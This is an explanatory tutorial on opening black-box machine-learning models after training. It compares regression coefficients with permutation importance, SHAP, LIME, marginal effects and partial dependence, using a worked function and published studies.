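# Opening black-box models after training: feature importance, coefficients and symbolic metamodels

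## What a black-box model is, and what would make it transparent

A machine-learning model is a function that an algorithm has fitted to examples. It takes inputs x, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns a prediction f(x), such as the patient's risk of heart disease. After training, the function stays fixed. A black-box model is a trained model whose prediction a user can obtain for any input, but whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to understand. In *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2019) assume that they can evaluate f at any input but know nothing about its internal structure.

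Post-hoc methods describe a black-box model after training, without changing it. Some, of which SHAP and LIME are the best known, score how much each input matters. Others fit a table of coefficients or an equation to the model's predictions. The main question about all of these methods is whether they provide everything a regression equation does or only rank the inputs. The regression equation is therefore the standard of comparison, so it comes first.

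### Reading a regression table, and why a network has none

The figures below come from the online chapter *Multiple Linear Regression*, where an analyst predicts children's Grade 2 verbal test scores from their Grade 1 scores and their fathers' education.

| | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 25.42 | 0.29 |
| Grade 1 verbal score | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Father's education | 0.41 | 0.12 |

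EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Reading a Regression Table* advises finding the outcome first. Here it is the Grade 2 score, in test points. The analyst had subtracted the average from both inputs, so the intercept, about 25.4 points, is the expected score of a child who was average on both. The next line gives the coefficient for the Grade 1 score. If two children's fathers have the same education but one child scored a point higher in Grade 1, that child's expected Grade 2 score is 0.67 points higher. The plus sign gives the direction, and 0.67 gives the size in Grade 2 points per Grade 1 point. The standard error measures how far the estimate would typically stray if the analyst drew a fresh sample of children. Two standard errors either way give a range of roughly 0.56 to 0.78. The line for father's education reads the same way, but its range is much wider relative to the estimate (roughly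 0.18 to 0.65).

A coefficient is the signed amount by which a prediction changes when one input rises by one unit and the other inputs in the equation stay fixed. Its size depends on the input's units, so rescaling an input would change its coefficient without changing any prediction. The Grade 1 score is measured in test points and the father's education in steps on a scale, so the larger coefficient for the Grade 1 score (0.67, against 0.41) doesn't show that it matters more. Readers can still use the table to calculate predictions. For a child five points above average in Grade 1 whose father has average education, the predicted score is 25.42 + 5 × 0.67, or about 28.8.

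Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, worked through what goes missing when a neural network replaces such an equation. Their example predicts the mathematics grades of pupils in Portugal, on a scale from 0 to 20. A linear model with one input, the grade in Portuguese measured from its average, gives 10.46 + 0.77x, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.91 for the slope. A three-layer network cut the mean squared error on unseen pupils from 16.0 to 8.9, though it also had all the other recorded attributes to draw on. The network is an equation too:

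σ₃(W₃σ₂(W₂σ₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃)

Each W is a grid of weights, each b is a list of offsets, and each σ is a simple function that the network applies to every number passing through. The owner can print all of this but can't interpret any one number by itself, because its effect depends on everything else in the network. A large weight in W₁, for example, may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged.

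A boosted-tree ensemble is hard to interpret for a similar reason. A person can follow a single decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the patient over 60? is the tumour larger than 2 cm?) ending in a number. Boosting adds up the outputs of hundreds of trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Age may appear in most of them, with a different threshold each time and after different questions, so no single number in the model is the effect of age.

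### Four accounts of one function

Suppose a black-box model has learned exactly this function:

f(x1, x2) = 2(x1² − 1) + x2

The inputs x1 and x2 are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, with average 0 and standard deviation 1. We call this function the worked function. A user who can only query the model does not see the formula. The contents of a good account depend on which of four things the user wants, listed below from least to most demanding for the method.

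| Account | Question it answers | Correct answer for the worked function |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of inputs | Which inputs matter most to the predictions? | x1, with 8/9 of the variance; then x2, with 1/9 |
| Direction and size | Which way, and how far, does the prediction move when one input rises by one unit? | For x2, up by 1 everywhere. For x1, by 4x1 + 2, which is negative below −0.5 and positive above it |
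| Full equation | What is the output for any input, and how do the inputs combine? | 2(x1² − 1) + x2 |
| Internal computation | By what steps does the model reach its output? | The function alone does not settle it |

The variance shares are fractions of a total variance of 9. The square of a standard normal variable has variance 2, doubling the square multiplies its variance by four to give 8, and x2 adds 1.

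An importance score measures how much an input matters over a whole dataset, and an importance ranking orders the inputs by these scores. An attribution is the share of a single prediction that a method credits to one input. An importance ranking of the worked function puts x1 far ahead but doesn't show whether raising x1 raises the prediction. Similarly, a refused loan applicant who learns only that "number of open accounts" counted most cannot tell whether to open an account or close one. The survey *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) makes a related criticism of attributions, that they often carry too little information about how a model works.

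A direction and a size are enough to describe x2's effect on the prediction. No single coefficient works for x1, because the prediction falls by 2 as x1 goes from −1 to 0 and rises by 2 as x1 goes from 0 to 1. A good explanation has to report this change in direction, which a table with one row per input can't show.

The equation can include it. Alaa and van der Schaar point out that clinical guidelines already ask for prognostic models in the form of an equation, and they propose to supply one through a symbolic metamodel, a mathematical expression fitted to the black-box model's outputs. A user who has the equation and the distribution of the inputs can work out the ranking and the slopes. The distribution is necessary because, in a population where x1 hardly varied, x2 would top the ranking under the same equation.

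Even an equation that matches a model's outputs perfectly doesn't show how the model computes them. One program could square x1 and subtract 1, and another could multiply x1 − 1 by x1 + 1. They agree on every input, so comparing their outputs couldn't tell them apart. A neural network would probably do neither and instead piece the curve together from many small bends.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

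*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) provides the standard vocabulary for these differences. Lipton separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which concerns whatever else a user can learn from the model. He distinguishes three senses of transparency.

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction.
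- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own, as the 0.67 in the regression table does.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure. For a linear model one can prove that training reaches a unique solution; for deep networks, Lipton wrote, nobody could guarantee in advance that training would work on a new problem.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts readable models by the same three properties, and puts symbolic regression, the search for a short expression that fits given data, under simulatability. Lipton left open how to measure these properties. In the survey behind *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020), people answered multiple-choice questions about formulas. Questions about a formula's output measured simulatability, and questions about how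 it behaves as one variable moves through an interval measured decomposability. The worked function would probably do well on both measures, but a correct formula forty terms long would not.

Lipton's doubts about linear models, which people routinely call interpretable without argument, also stem from length. Nobody can step through a linear model with enough inputs, or say what a coefficient refers to when the inputs are heavily engineered. He thought a compact neural network could well be more transparent than a very deep decision tree. Even a small table of coefficients can mislead. The coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Presumably frail people get vaccinated more often, so a model without those inputs attributes the effect of their frailty to the vaccine. Regression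 is therefore a standard worth matching only when the equation is short, the inputs mean something to the reader, and the reader knows which other inputs the model included.

Lipton (2016) also wrote, in the first version of the essay, that the line between transparency and post-hoc explanation is not absolute. An extracted equation has features of both. A reader can simulate it from end to end, but it is a post-hoc description of the original model, which remains as opaque as before.

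### Behaviour, mechanism and world

An explanation can be about the model's behaviour (which outputs go with which inputs), its inner mechanism (the steps that produce those outputs) or the world the training data came from. People switch between these without noticing, but each kind of explanation needs different evidence.

Access to a model's outputs is enough for claims about its behaviour but is a poor basis for claims about its mechanism. Claims about mechanism are hard to settle even when every weight is available, as a dispute over some very small networks shows. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 59, as a clock face does with 12. They reported that networks of slightly different design had learned different algorithms. In the "Clock", the network places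 each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. In the "Pizza", it averages the two points on the circle and works out which slice the midpoint falls in. For one network, once the team had isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the output scores and the Clock formula for about 75%.

That looked fairly conclusive until Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded trained networks of both designs from the first team's repository and found nearly identical geometry inside them. They concluded that both designs implement the same algorithm, and that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already described one abstract procedure behind both, though it noted low-level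 differences. The disagreement is therefore partly about how coarse a description of a mechanism may be. The networks' answers alone can't help resolve it, because both give correct sums.

Post-hoc methods that only query the model are therefore meant to explain its behaviour. Alaa and van der Schaar say that they explain the trained model's response surface, which is the map from inputs to predictions.

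The more common and more damaging mistake is to treat an explanation of a model as evidence about the world. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business-research papers that used SHAP or LIME, and found that about 42.5% read the explanations as evidence about the data, for instance about what customers want. The explanations describe how a model gets from inputs to a prediction, and the same relation may not hold between the inputs and real outcomes. The team's simulations show that models with nearly identical accuracy can produce markedly different explanations, which cannot all be right about those outcomes.

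Lipton's best-known example, taken from Caruana and colleagues, is a model for predicting death from pneumonia that assigned lower risk to patients with asthma. "Asthma lowers the predicted risk" correctly described the model's behaviour. It also matched the records, in which asthmatic patients died less often, presumably because doctors treated them more aggressively. But it was false as a claim about what asthma does to a patient with pneumonia, and a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first could have killed people. Freiesleben and colleagues similarly distinguish auditing a model from learning about the phenomenon behind it, and hold that without further assumptions even the second yields only associations. Ordinary regression has the same limit, and so would a perfect extraction from a black-box model.

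### Surrogates, fidelity and faithfulness

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to a black-box model's outputs, where an ordinary regression would use the original outcomes. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's, and researchers often give it as R²:

R² = 1 − (average squared gap between surrogate and model) ÷ (variance of the model's outputs)

A fidelity of 1 means the surrogate matches the model perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always giving the model's average output. The formula doesn't use real outcomes, so a surrogate can have a fidelity of 0.99 to a model that predicts badly.

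Faithfulness is whether an explanation correctly represents the model behaviour it claims to describe. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use a stricter definition, which requires an explanation to represent the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their worst case, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but unfaithful explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They also found that much of the literature assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Treating high fidelity as proof of mechanism relies on this assumption, but the two programs for the worked function are a counterexample because they compute the same outputs in different ways.

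No one can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers use proxies for it, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, and different proxies may capture different things. Claims about a model's behaviour are easier to check, because researchers can query the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests language models' explanations of their own answers by having an observer predict the model's output on a related input, once with the explanation and once without. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions.

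Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation to fail somewhere, because an approximation loses information, and asked for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes-or-no verdict. The worked function shows why a single number can't measure that degree. The surrogate 2(x1² − 1), which leaves out x2, has an R² of 8/9, about 0.89, which many people would accept. Someone who relied on it would predict well whenever x1 changed, but would be wrong every time x2 changed alone.

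## Ranking the inputs by importance, and what a ranking leaves out

Researchers who explain a black-box model usually only rank its inputs by importance. For example, *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (Dong, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 190 studies published up to June 2023 that used machine learning to predict deaths and complications after surgery. Only 56 of the studies used any explanation method. Of those, 26 used SHAP, 16 used a score specific to decision trees, 10 used the coefficients of a linear model, and 3 used a method such as permutation importance.

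Permutation importance, SHAP and LIME all work on any model the user can query, but they measure different things. For the function in the worked example, they give quite different numbers for the same input.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts after someone scrambles one of its inputs. The procedure is short:

1. Calculate the model's average error on a dataset with known outcomes.
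2. Shuffle one input's column, so that each row keeps its outcome and its other inputs but takes this input's value from another row.
3. Calculate the average error again, without retraining the model.
4. Subtract the original error from the new one.

As a formula:

importance of xj = average L(y, f(x with xj shuffled)) − average L(y, f(x))

Here y is the real outcome and L is the loss, such as the squared difference between y and the prediction. Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici studied it for any kind of model. They divide the new error by the original one instead of subtracting, and call the ratio model reliance. A ratio of 2 means scrambling the input doubles the error, and a ratio of 1 means the error stays the same.

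For the worked function, suppose the outcomes equal the model's predictions exactly, so the error before shuffling is 0. Shuffling x1 replaces it with an independent value x1′, and the prediction changes by 2x1² − 2x1′². Each term has variance 8, so the average squared error rises by 8 + 8 = 16. For x2 the rise is 1 + 1 = 2. The scores are in the same 8 to 1 proportion as the variance shares because, for a perfect predictor and squared error, permutation importance is twice the input's total index. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The total index is the variance that remains in the output, on average, once all the other inputs are fixed.

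### SHAP

Permutation importance measures each input's importance across a whole dataset, while SHAP divides a single prediction among the inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017) based SHAP on Shapley values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they split a joint payoff among the players.

The calculation starts from the model's average prediction, which is the best guess for someone who knows none of the inputs. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected prediction. Because the change may depend on which inputs are already known, SHAP averages it over every possible order:

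φi = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the expected prediction when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest are unknown. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. M inputs have 2^M possible sets, so software normally estimates the sum from a sample.

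The attributions and the average prediction always add up to the model's prediction. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only attributions with this property that also meet two conditions. A missing input must receive zero, and if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other inputs, its attribution must not fall.

The average prediction of the worked function is 0, and its prediction at x1 = 2 and x2 = −1 is 5. Learning that x1 is 2 raises the expected prediction by 6, whether or not x2 is known, and learning that x2 is −1 lowers it by 1, so the attributions are 6 and −1. Because the function is a sum of one term for each input, the attribution for x1 is always 2(x1² − 1), and the attribution for x2 is always the value of x2.

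Analysts turn attributions into a ranking by averaging their absolute values over the dataset. This gives 1.94 for x1 and 0.80 for x2. The order is the same as with permutation importance, but x1 now leads by about 2.4 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. Both ratios are valid, and they differ because squared error gives more weight to large changes than absolute values do.

An attribution has a sign and is in the units of the prediction, so readers easily mistake it for an effect. The table compares x1's attribution with how the prediction changes when x1 changes. The slope, 4x1, is the rate of change at that point.

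| x1 | SHAP value of x1 | Slope | Change in prediction if x1 rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | −8 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

At x1 = 1 the prediction rises steeply with x1, but the attribution is zero because a case with x1 = 1 gets the same prediction, on average, as a case about which nothing is known. At x1 = −2 the attribution is positive, yet raising x1 lowers the prediction.

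The same gap appears in a linear model, where a correct coefficient exists. Take f(x) = b + w1x1 + … + wMxM, and treat the inputs as independent. Before anyone knows xi, its term adds wi × mean(xi) to the expected prediction. Afterwards it adds wi × xi. The difference is the same whichever other inputs are already known, so averaging over the orders leaves it unchanged:

φi = wi × (xi − mean(xi))

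Lundberg and Lee give this result as a corollary. (They print b as the starting value, but for the attributions to add up it has to be the average prediction, which equals b only if the wi × mean(xi) terms sum to zero.)

In the regression of Grade 2 verbal scores, the coefficient of the Grade 1 score was 0.67. A child five points above average in Grade 1 gets an attribution of 3.35 for that score, a child five points below gets −3.35, and an average child gets 0, though an extra Grade 1 point raises the prediction by 0.67 for all three. Someone who knows that the model is linear can recover the coefficient by dividing the attribution by the distance from the mean, except for the average child. The same division doesn't give the slope of the worked function. At x1 = 2, it gives 6 ÷ 2 = 3, but the slope is 8.

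### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a small linear model to the black-box model's behaviour near one case. LIME, as they called it, first describes the case in terms that a person can follow, such as which words are present in a text or which patches are visible in an image. It then creates thousands of variations, for instance by deleting random words, and obtains the black-box model's prediction for each. Finally it fits a linear surrogate g, giving more weight to variations that resemble the original. In symbols, it looks for the g that minimises

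Σ over samples z of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

D is the distance between the sample and the original case x, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off with distance. Ω is a penalty for complexity. For text and images, Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words or patches in g. With 5,000 samples, explaining one prediction of a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop.

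They demonstrated such a short list on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94% of unseen posts correctly, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The model had learned to rely on words from the message headers. The names of the most important words were enough to reveal this, without units or an equation.

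When g uses the original numerical inputs instead of presence and absence, its coefficients are local slopes, each with a sign and a unit. They are closer to a regression table than anything SHAP provides, but they can depend on σ. Suppose that LIME samples from the worked function's own input distribution, measures straight-line distance and applies no penalty. At x1 = 1, where the true slope is 4, the coefficient of x1 is then 8 ÷ (2 + σ²), which gives 3.98 for σ = 0.1, 2.67 for σ = 1 and 0.73 for σ = 3. The coefficient of x2 is 1 for every σ, because the function is a straight line in x2. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns more generally that users should not overlook the sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if a model bends sharply even close to the case, no linear explanation may be faithful, and they suggested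 reporting how well g fits the samples.

LIME and SHAP are more closely related than these results suggest. Lundberg and Lee proved that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if the samples switch inputs on and off, the penalty is zero, and a sample with k of the M inputs switched on has the weight

(M − 1) ÷ [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of M. This version is called Kernel SHAP. The difference between a slope of 4 and an attribution of 0 at the same point therefore comes from what the samples vary: small steps around x1 = 1, or the presence and absence of the whole input.

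### Correlated inputs

The calculations so far relied on x1 and x2 being independent. In real data, shuffling one column can create impossible rows. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children, and people who finished high school before they were born. The training data contained no such cases, so the model's predictions for them depend on how it extrapolates, and any resulting errors affect the importance score. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) identifies this as a significant source of error in flexible models, with a bias that varies with the learning method and with how the inputs depend on each other.

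SHAP has the same problem. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the expected prediction given the known inputs, and computing it requires knowing how the unknown inputs vary with the known ones. As a shortcut, they suggest assuming independence. In practice, the software then fills in the unknown inputs from other rows of the data, so it too may run the model on a row describing a retired child.

One remedy is to shuffle only in ways that keep each row plausible. Fisher and colleagues proposed predicting the input from the other inputs, shuffling only the prediction errors, and adding them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this still puts some points outside the range of the data. Their version converts each input to a normal scale by rank, shuffles the errors on that scale, and converts the result back. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the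 real ones if the inputs are jointly normal on the converted scale. That is a strong condition, and the method also needs a good model of how the inputs depend on each other.

Even a perfect remedy changes what the score measures. Suppose that x1 and x2 in the worked function had a correlation of 0.95. Unrestricted shuffling would still give scores of 16 and 2. Drawing each input's new values only from cases with the same value of the other input would give about 3.0 and 0.2. Extrapolation error doesn't cause the drop, because the function is exact everywhere. The restricted scores are lower because they count only the information in each input that the other doesn't supply.

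The plausible version of SHAP can credit an input that the model never uses, because that input helps predict one the model does use. Suppose a model ignores x1 and returns x2. If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.95, learning that x1 = 2 raises the expected value of x2 to 1.9, and averaging over the two possible orders gives x1 an attribution of 0.95. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses race would find this version seriously misleading, but someone studying which measurements carry information about a disease might prefer it.

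*Beyond the Black Box* (2025), the Munich Center for Machine Learning's summary of a guide by its members, describes a doctor who gets different answers from two importance methods about whether cholesterol or blood pressure matters more. One method is permutation importance, and the other retrains the model without the input and measures the loss of accuracy. According to the guide, an input can be informative by itself or informative given all the others, and no single score can measure both. A ranking is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says how the method removed each input and what happened to the inputs correlated with it.

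### Missing sign, unit, shape and uncertainty

Even a trustworthy ranking that accounts for correlation lacks most of the information in a regression table.

Permutation importance has no sign, because scrambling a helpful input raises the error whichever way the input pushes the prediction. It also has no usable unit, since the 16 for x1 is in squared units of the prediction and doesn't refer to any particular change in x1. Nor does it show the shape of the relation. Replacing the U-shaped curve 2(x1² − 1) in the worked function with the rising line 2.83x1 or the falling line −2.83x1 leaves the permutation importance of x1 at 16.

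SHAP does better if the analyst keeps the individual attributions. Dong and colleagues credit it with showing both direction and size, and a plot of x1's attributions against x1 would show the U-shape of the example function. But the direction comes from the plot. Averaging the absolute values to make a ranking removes it, and the sign of a single attribution isn't the direction of the effect, as the case of x1 = −2 shows.

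Importance scores vary with the random shuffle, the sample of rows and the training run, but they are often reported without any measure of uncertainty. This omission is more a matter of habit than of principle. Regression tables normally include standard errors, and Dong and colleagues consider confidence intervals essential for interpreting coefficients. Fisher and colleagues developed a way to report one kind of uncertainty in importance, which arises because many models may predict about equally well while differing greatly in how much they rely on an input. Their measure, model class reliance, is the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on an input among all models of a chosen type whose accuracy is close to the best.

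They applied it to COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. They concluded that race, sex and unrecorded stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. The range covers COMPAS itself only if at least one accurate model of the chosen type relies on those inputs as much as COMPAS does. Outsiders can't verify whether such a model exists.

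### What a ranking offers that coefficients do not

A good reply to these complaints is that permutation importance puts all the inputs on one scale, the loss of accuracy. Vebman (2023), in *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest*, studied how often US Supreme Court justices interrupt the lawyers who argue before them. A linear model of interruptions might have one coefficient for the lawyer's gender and another for the lawyer's experience. The coefficients have different units, so comparing them can't show which input matters more.

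Vebman also points out that importance depends on the input values that actually occur. An input that hardly varies may have a large coefficient but make little difference to a typical decision. In the worked function, cutting the standard deviation of x1 from 1 to 0.3 would lower its permutation importance from 16 to about 0.13, far below x2's importance of 2.

*Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) makes a similar case against ranking inputs by their coefficients, even when all inputs are on a common scale. Its example is a group of linear models that give one input the same coefficient, 0.5. The equal coefficients suggest that the input is equally important to all the models, but coefficients, unlike model reliance, don't account for correlations among the inputs.

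An importance score is enough to answer some questions. Vebman proves that, with squared error and the best possible predictor, scrambling an input leaves the error unchanged if and only if the input makes no difference to the average decision once the other inputs are known. An investigator could therefore use the score to test whether an admissions office uses race at all, without a coefficient.

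Even so, a ranking isn't equivalent to an equation. Fisher and colleagues' formula for how much a linear model relies on an input implies that, if the model is correct, permuting the input raises the squared error by 2 × (coefficient)² × (variance of the input). Only someone who already knows that the model is linear can work back from the importance scores and variances to the size of each coefficient, and even they can't recover its sign.

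### When an attribution is no better than a guess

People often use attributions to learn how changing one input would affect a prediction, as a loan applicant might. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that for a large class of models, an attribution is not guaranteed to answer such questions better than chance.

The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. SHAP and integrated gradients both have these properties. Integrated gradients adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the case being explained.

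The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. The second assumption is that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple linear pieces outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

Now choose any two behaviours near the case, say "rising" and "falling", and any rule for deciding between them from the attribution. Let specificity be the chance that the rule accepts "rising" when it is true, and sensitivity the chance that the rule detects "falling" when that is true, each for the model on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

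specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, and so does equally well.

The proof uses the baseline. A model's behaviour far from the case affects its average prediction and therefore, by completeness, the attribution. In the worked function, the attribution of x1 at x1 = 1 is 0 and the slope is 4. Adding 100 to every prediction with x1 below −2, which happens in about 2.3% of cases, raises the average prediction by 2.3, so the attribution at x1 = 1 falls to −2.3. The model has not changed near x1 = 1, and the slope is still 4. With changes of this kind, Bilodeau and colleagues can pair any local behaviour with any attribution.

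This is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that SHAP is misleading about a particular trained model, and it doesn't apply when the user knows that the model is linear. But failures also occur in cases that aren't contrived. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a simple family of curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

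They also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. For a sample of test cases, they asked whether raising an input would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. They checked the answers by changing the input by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME, which use only the model's behaviour near the test case, did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was about as good as chance on images.

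The mistake has practical consequences. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took Shapley values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival results. The worked function at x1 = 1 is a counterexample to that inference.

The theorem doesn't apply to direct queries, because they don't use a baseline average. A user who wants to know what raising x1 from 1 to 2 does when x2 = 0 needs only two queries, which return f(1, 0) = 0 and f(2, 0) = 6. Harder questions take more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark, given a known limit on how fast its output can change. About 20,000 queries are enough to detect a response more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may vary together, so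 brute force works only for narrow questions. Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the question precisely before choosing a method.

### Irrelevant inputs with high attributions

Even for a single decision, a ranking can put the inputs in a questionable order. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. An input is relevant under this definition if it belongs to at least one minimal set of inputs whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other inputs take. A set is minimal if removing any input would break the guarantee.

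The follow-up paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), includes a truth table with four yes-or-no inputs. The output is 1 if input 4 is on and exactly two of the other three are on, and otherwise it is 0. When all four are on, the output is 0 because inputs 1, 2 and 3 are all on. Those three inputs are the only minimal set that guarantees this output when fixed, so input 4 is irrelevant. Yet if all 16 combinations are equally likely, the Shapley formula gives input 4 an attribution of 0.172 and each of the relevant inputs −0.120, so a ranking by absolute size puts the irrelevant input first.

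Huang and Marques-Silva prove that functions with such defects exist for any number of inputs above two or three. They also report that the SHAP software, which approximates Shapley values, almost never ranked the inputs in the same order as an exact calculation.

A defender of SHAP can answer that it was never meant to measure relevance in this sense. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge a similar objection to earlier criticisms, that some explanation methods aim to order the inputs and not to select a sufficient set. Input 4 does affect the average output, because learning that it is on doubles the proportion of combinations with output 1, from 3 in 16 to 3 in 8. SHAP correctly records this increase. The example also assumes that all combinations are equally likely, which is rarely true of real data, and a different distribution would change the attributions.

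The defence is correct under the definition, but it doesn't make the ranking useful to someone facing this particular decision. Switching off input 1, 2 or 3 changes the output to 1, while switching off input 4 does nothing. Someone who started with the highest-ranked input, input 4, would start with the only one that can't change the result by itself. Four queries to the model would have shown this.

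## Obtaining a direction and a size for each input

Two queries show how changing one input changes one prediction. Describing the whole model takes many such comparisons, which analysts combine into an average, a curve for each input, or a table of coefficients. Each step towards a table of coefficients makes the summary shorter and easier to read but hides more of what the model does.

### Marginal effects

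Economists and social scientists call the change in a prediction when an input changes a marginal effect. Most software calculates it as a derivative, the slope of the prediction at the case in question. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, recommend the forward difference instead:

marginal effect = f(x with xj raised by h) − f(x)

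The analyst chooses the step h. The forward difference is the exact change in the prediction over that step, whereas the slope gives the right change only if the function is a straight line. Slopes are even less useful for decision trees and boosted trees. A tree's predictions are constant between thresholds, so the slope is zero for almost every case, however heavily the tree relies on the input. The forward difference can measure the change if the step is long enough to cross a threshold.

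The step should fit the question and the units. For the effect of one extra kilogram of body weight, h is 1 if the data are in kilograms and 1,000 if they are in grams. A long step can also move a case outside the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a noisy curve y = x², with x between −5 and 5, and took steps of 1. Every step from a case above 4 ended where the forest had no training data, and the effects there were erratic. They advise shortening such steps.

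A forward difference doesn't show what happens between its two endpoints. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore also report an R², which measures how well a straight line between the endpoints fits the predictions along the way. In the worked function, the R² is 0.98 for a step from x1 = 2 to 3 and 0.63 for a step from 0 to 1. From −1 to 1, the prediction falls by 2 and then rises by 2, so the marginal effect is 0. The R² for that step is −5 because the line fits much worse than a constant equal to the average prediction.

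Many analysts average the marginal effects over the dataset to get one number per input, like a coefficient. This works for x2, whose average is 1. For x1, raising the input by 1 and lowering it by 1 both raise the prediction by 2 on average, and the average slope is 0. Scholbeck and colleagues reject the single average for non-linear models because effects with opposite signs can cancel out. They suggest fitting a regression tree to the marginal effects to group cases with similar effects, then averaging within each group. Even a single split, at x1 = 0, describes x1 much better than any one number, with an average effect of a unit increase of about −1.2 for the negative half of the cases and 5.2 for the positive half.

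### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

A curve avoids having to choose groups. To draw a partial dependence plot, the analyst sets one input to the same value v in every row of the dataset, leaves the other inputs alone, averages the predictions, and repeats this for a range of values:

PDj(v) = average over all rows i of f(v, the other inputs of row i)

For the worked function this gives 2(v² − 1) for x1 and v for x2, which are the two terms of the equation. The plots show the direction and size of each effect, and the turning point at zero for x1. Drawing a separate curve for each row (an individual conditional expectation plot) also shows whether the rows respond differently. For example, if a model returned x1 × x2, with independent inputs centred on zero, the partial dependence plot for x1 would be flat, but the separate curves would be straight lines with a different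 slope for each value of x2.

Partial dependence has the same weakness as unrestricted shuffling when inputs are correlated. It pairs v with every row's other inputs, even when the combination never occurs. Averaging the predictions only over rows where the input is already close to v avoids this problem, but it mixes the input's effect with the effects of correlated inputs. Suppose x1 and x2 in the worked function had a correlation of 0.95. Rows with a high or low x2 would usually also have a high or low x1, and the curve for x2 would be 1.805(v² − 1) + v. The straight-line effect of x2 would look like a U because the curve would include the effect of x1.

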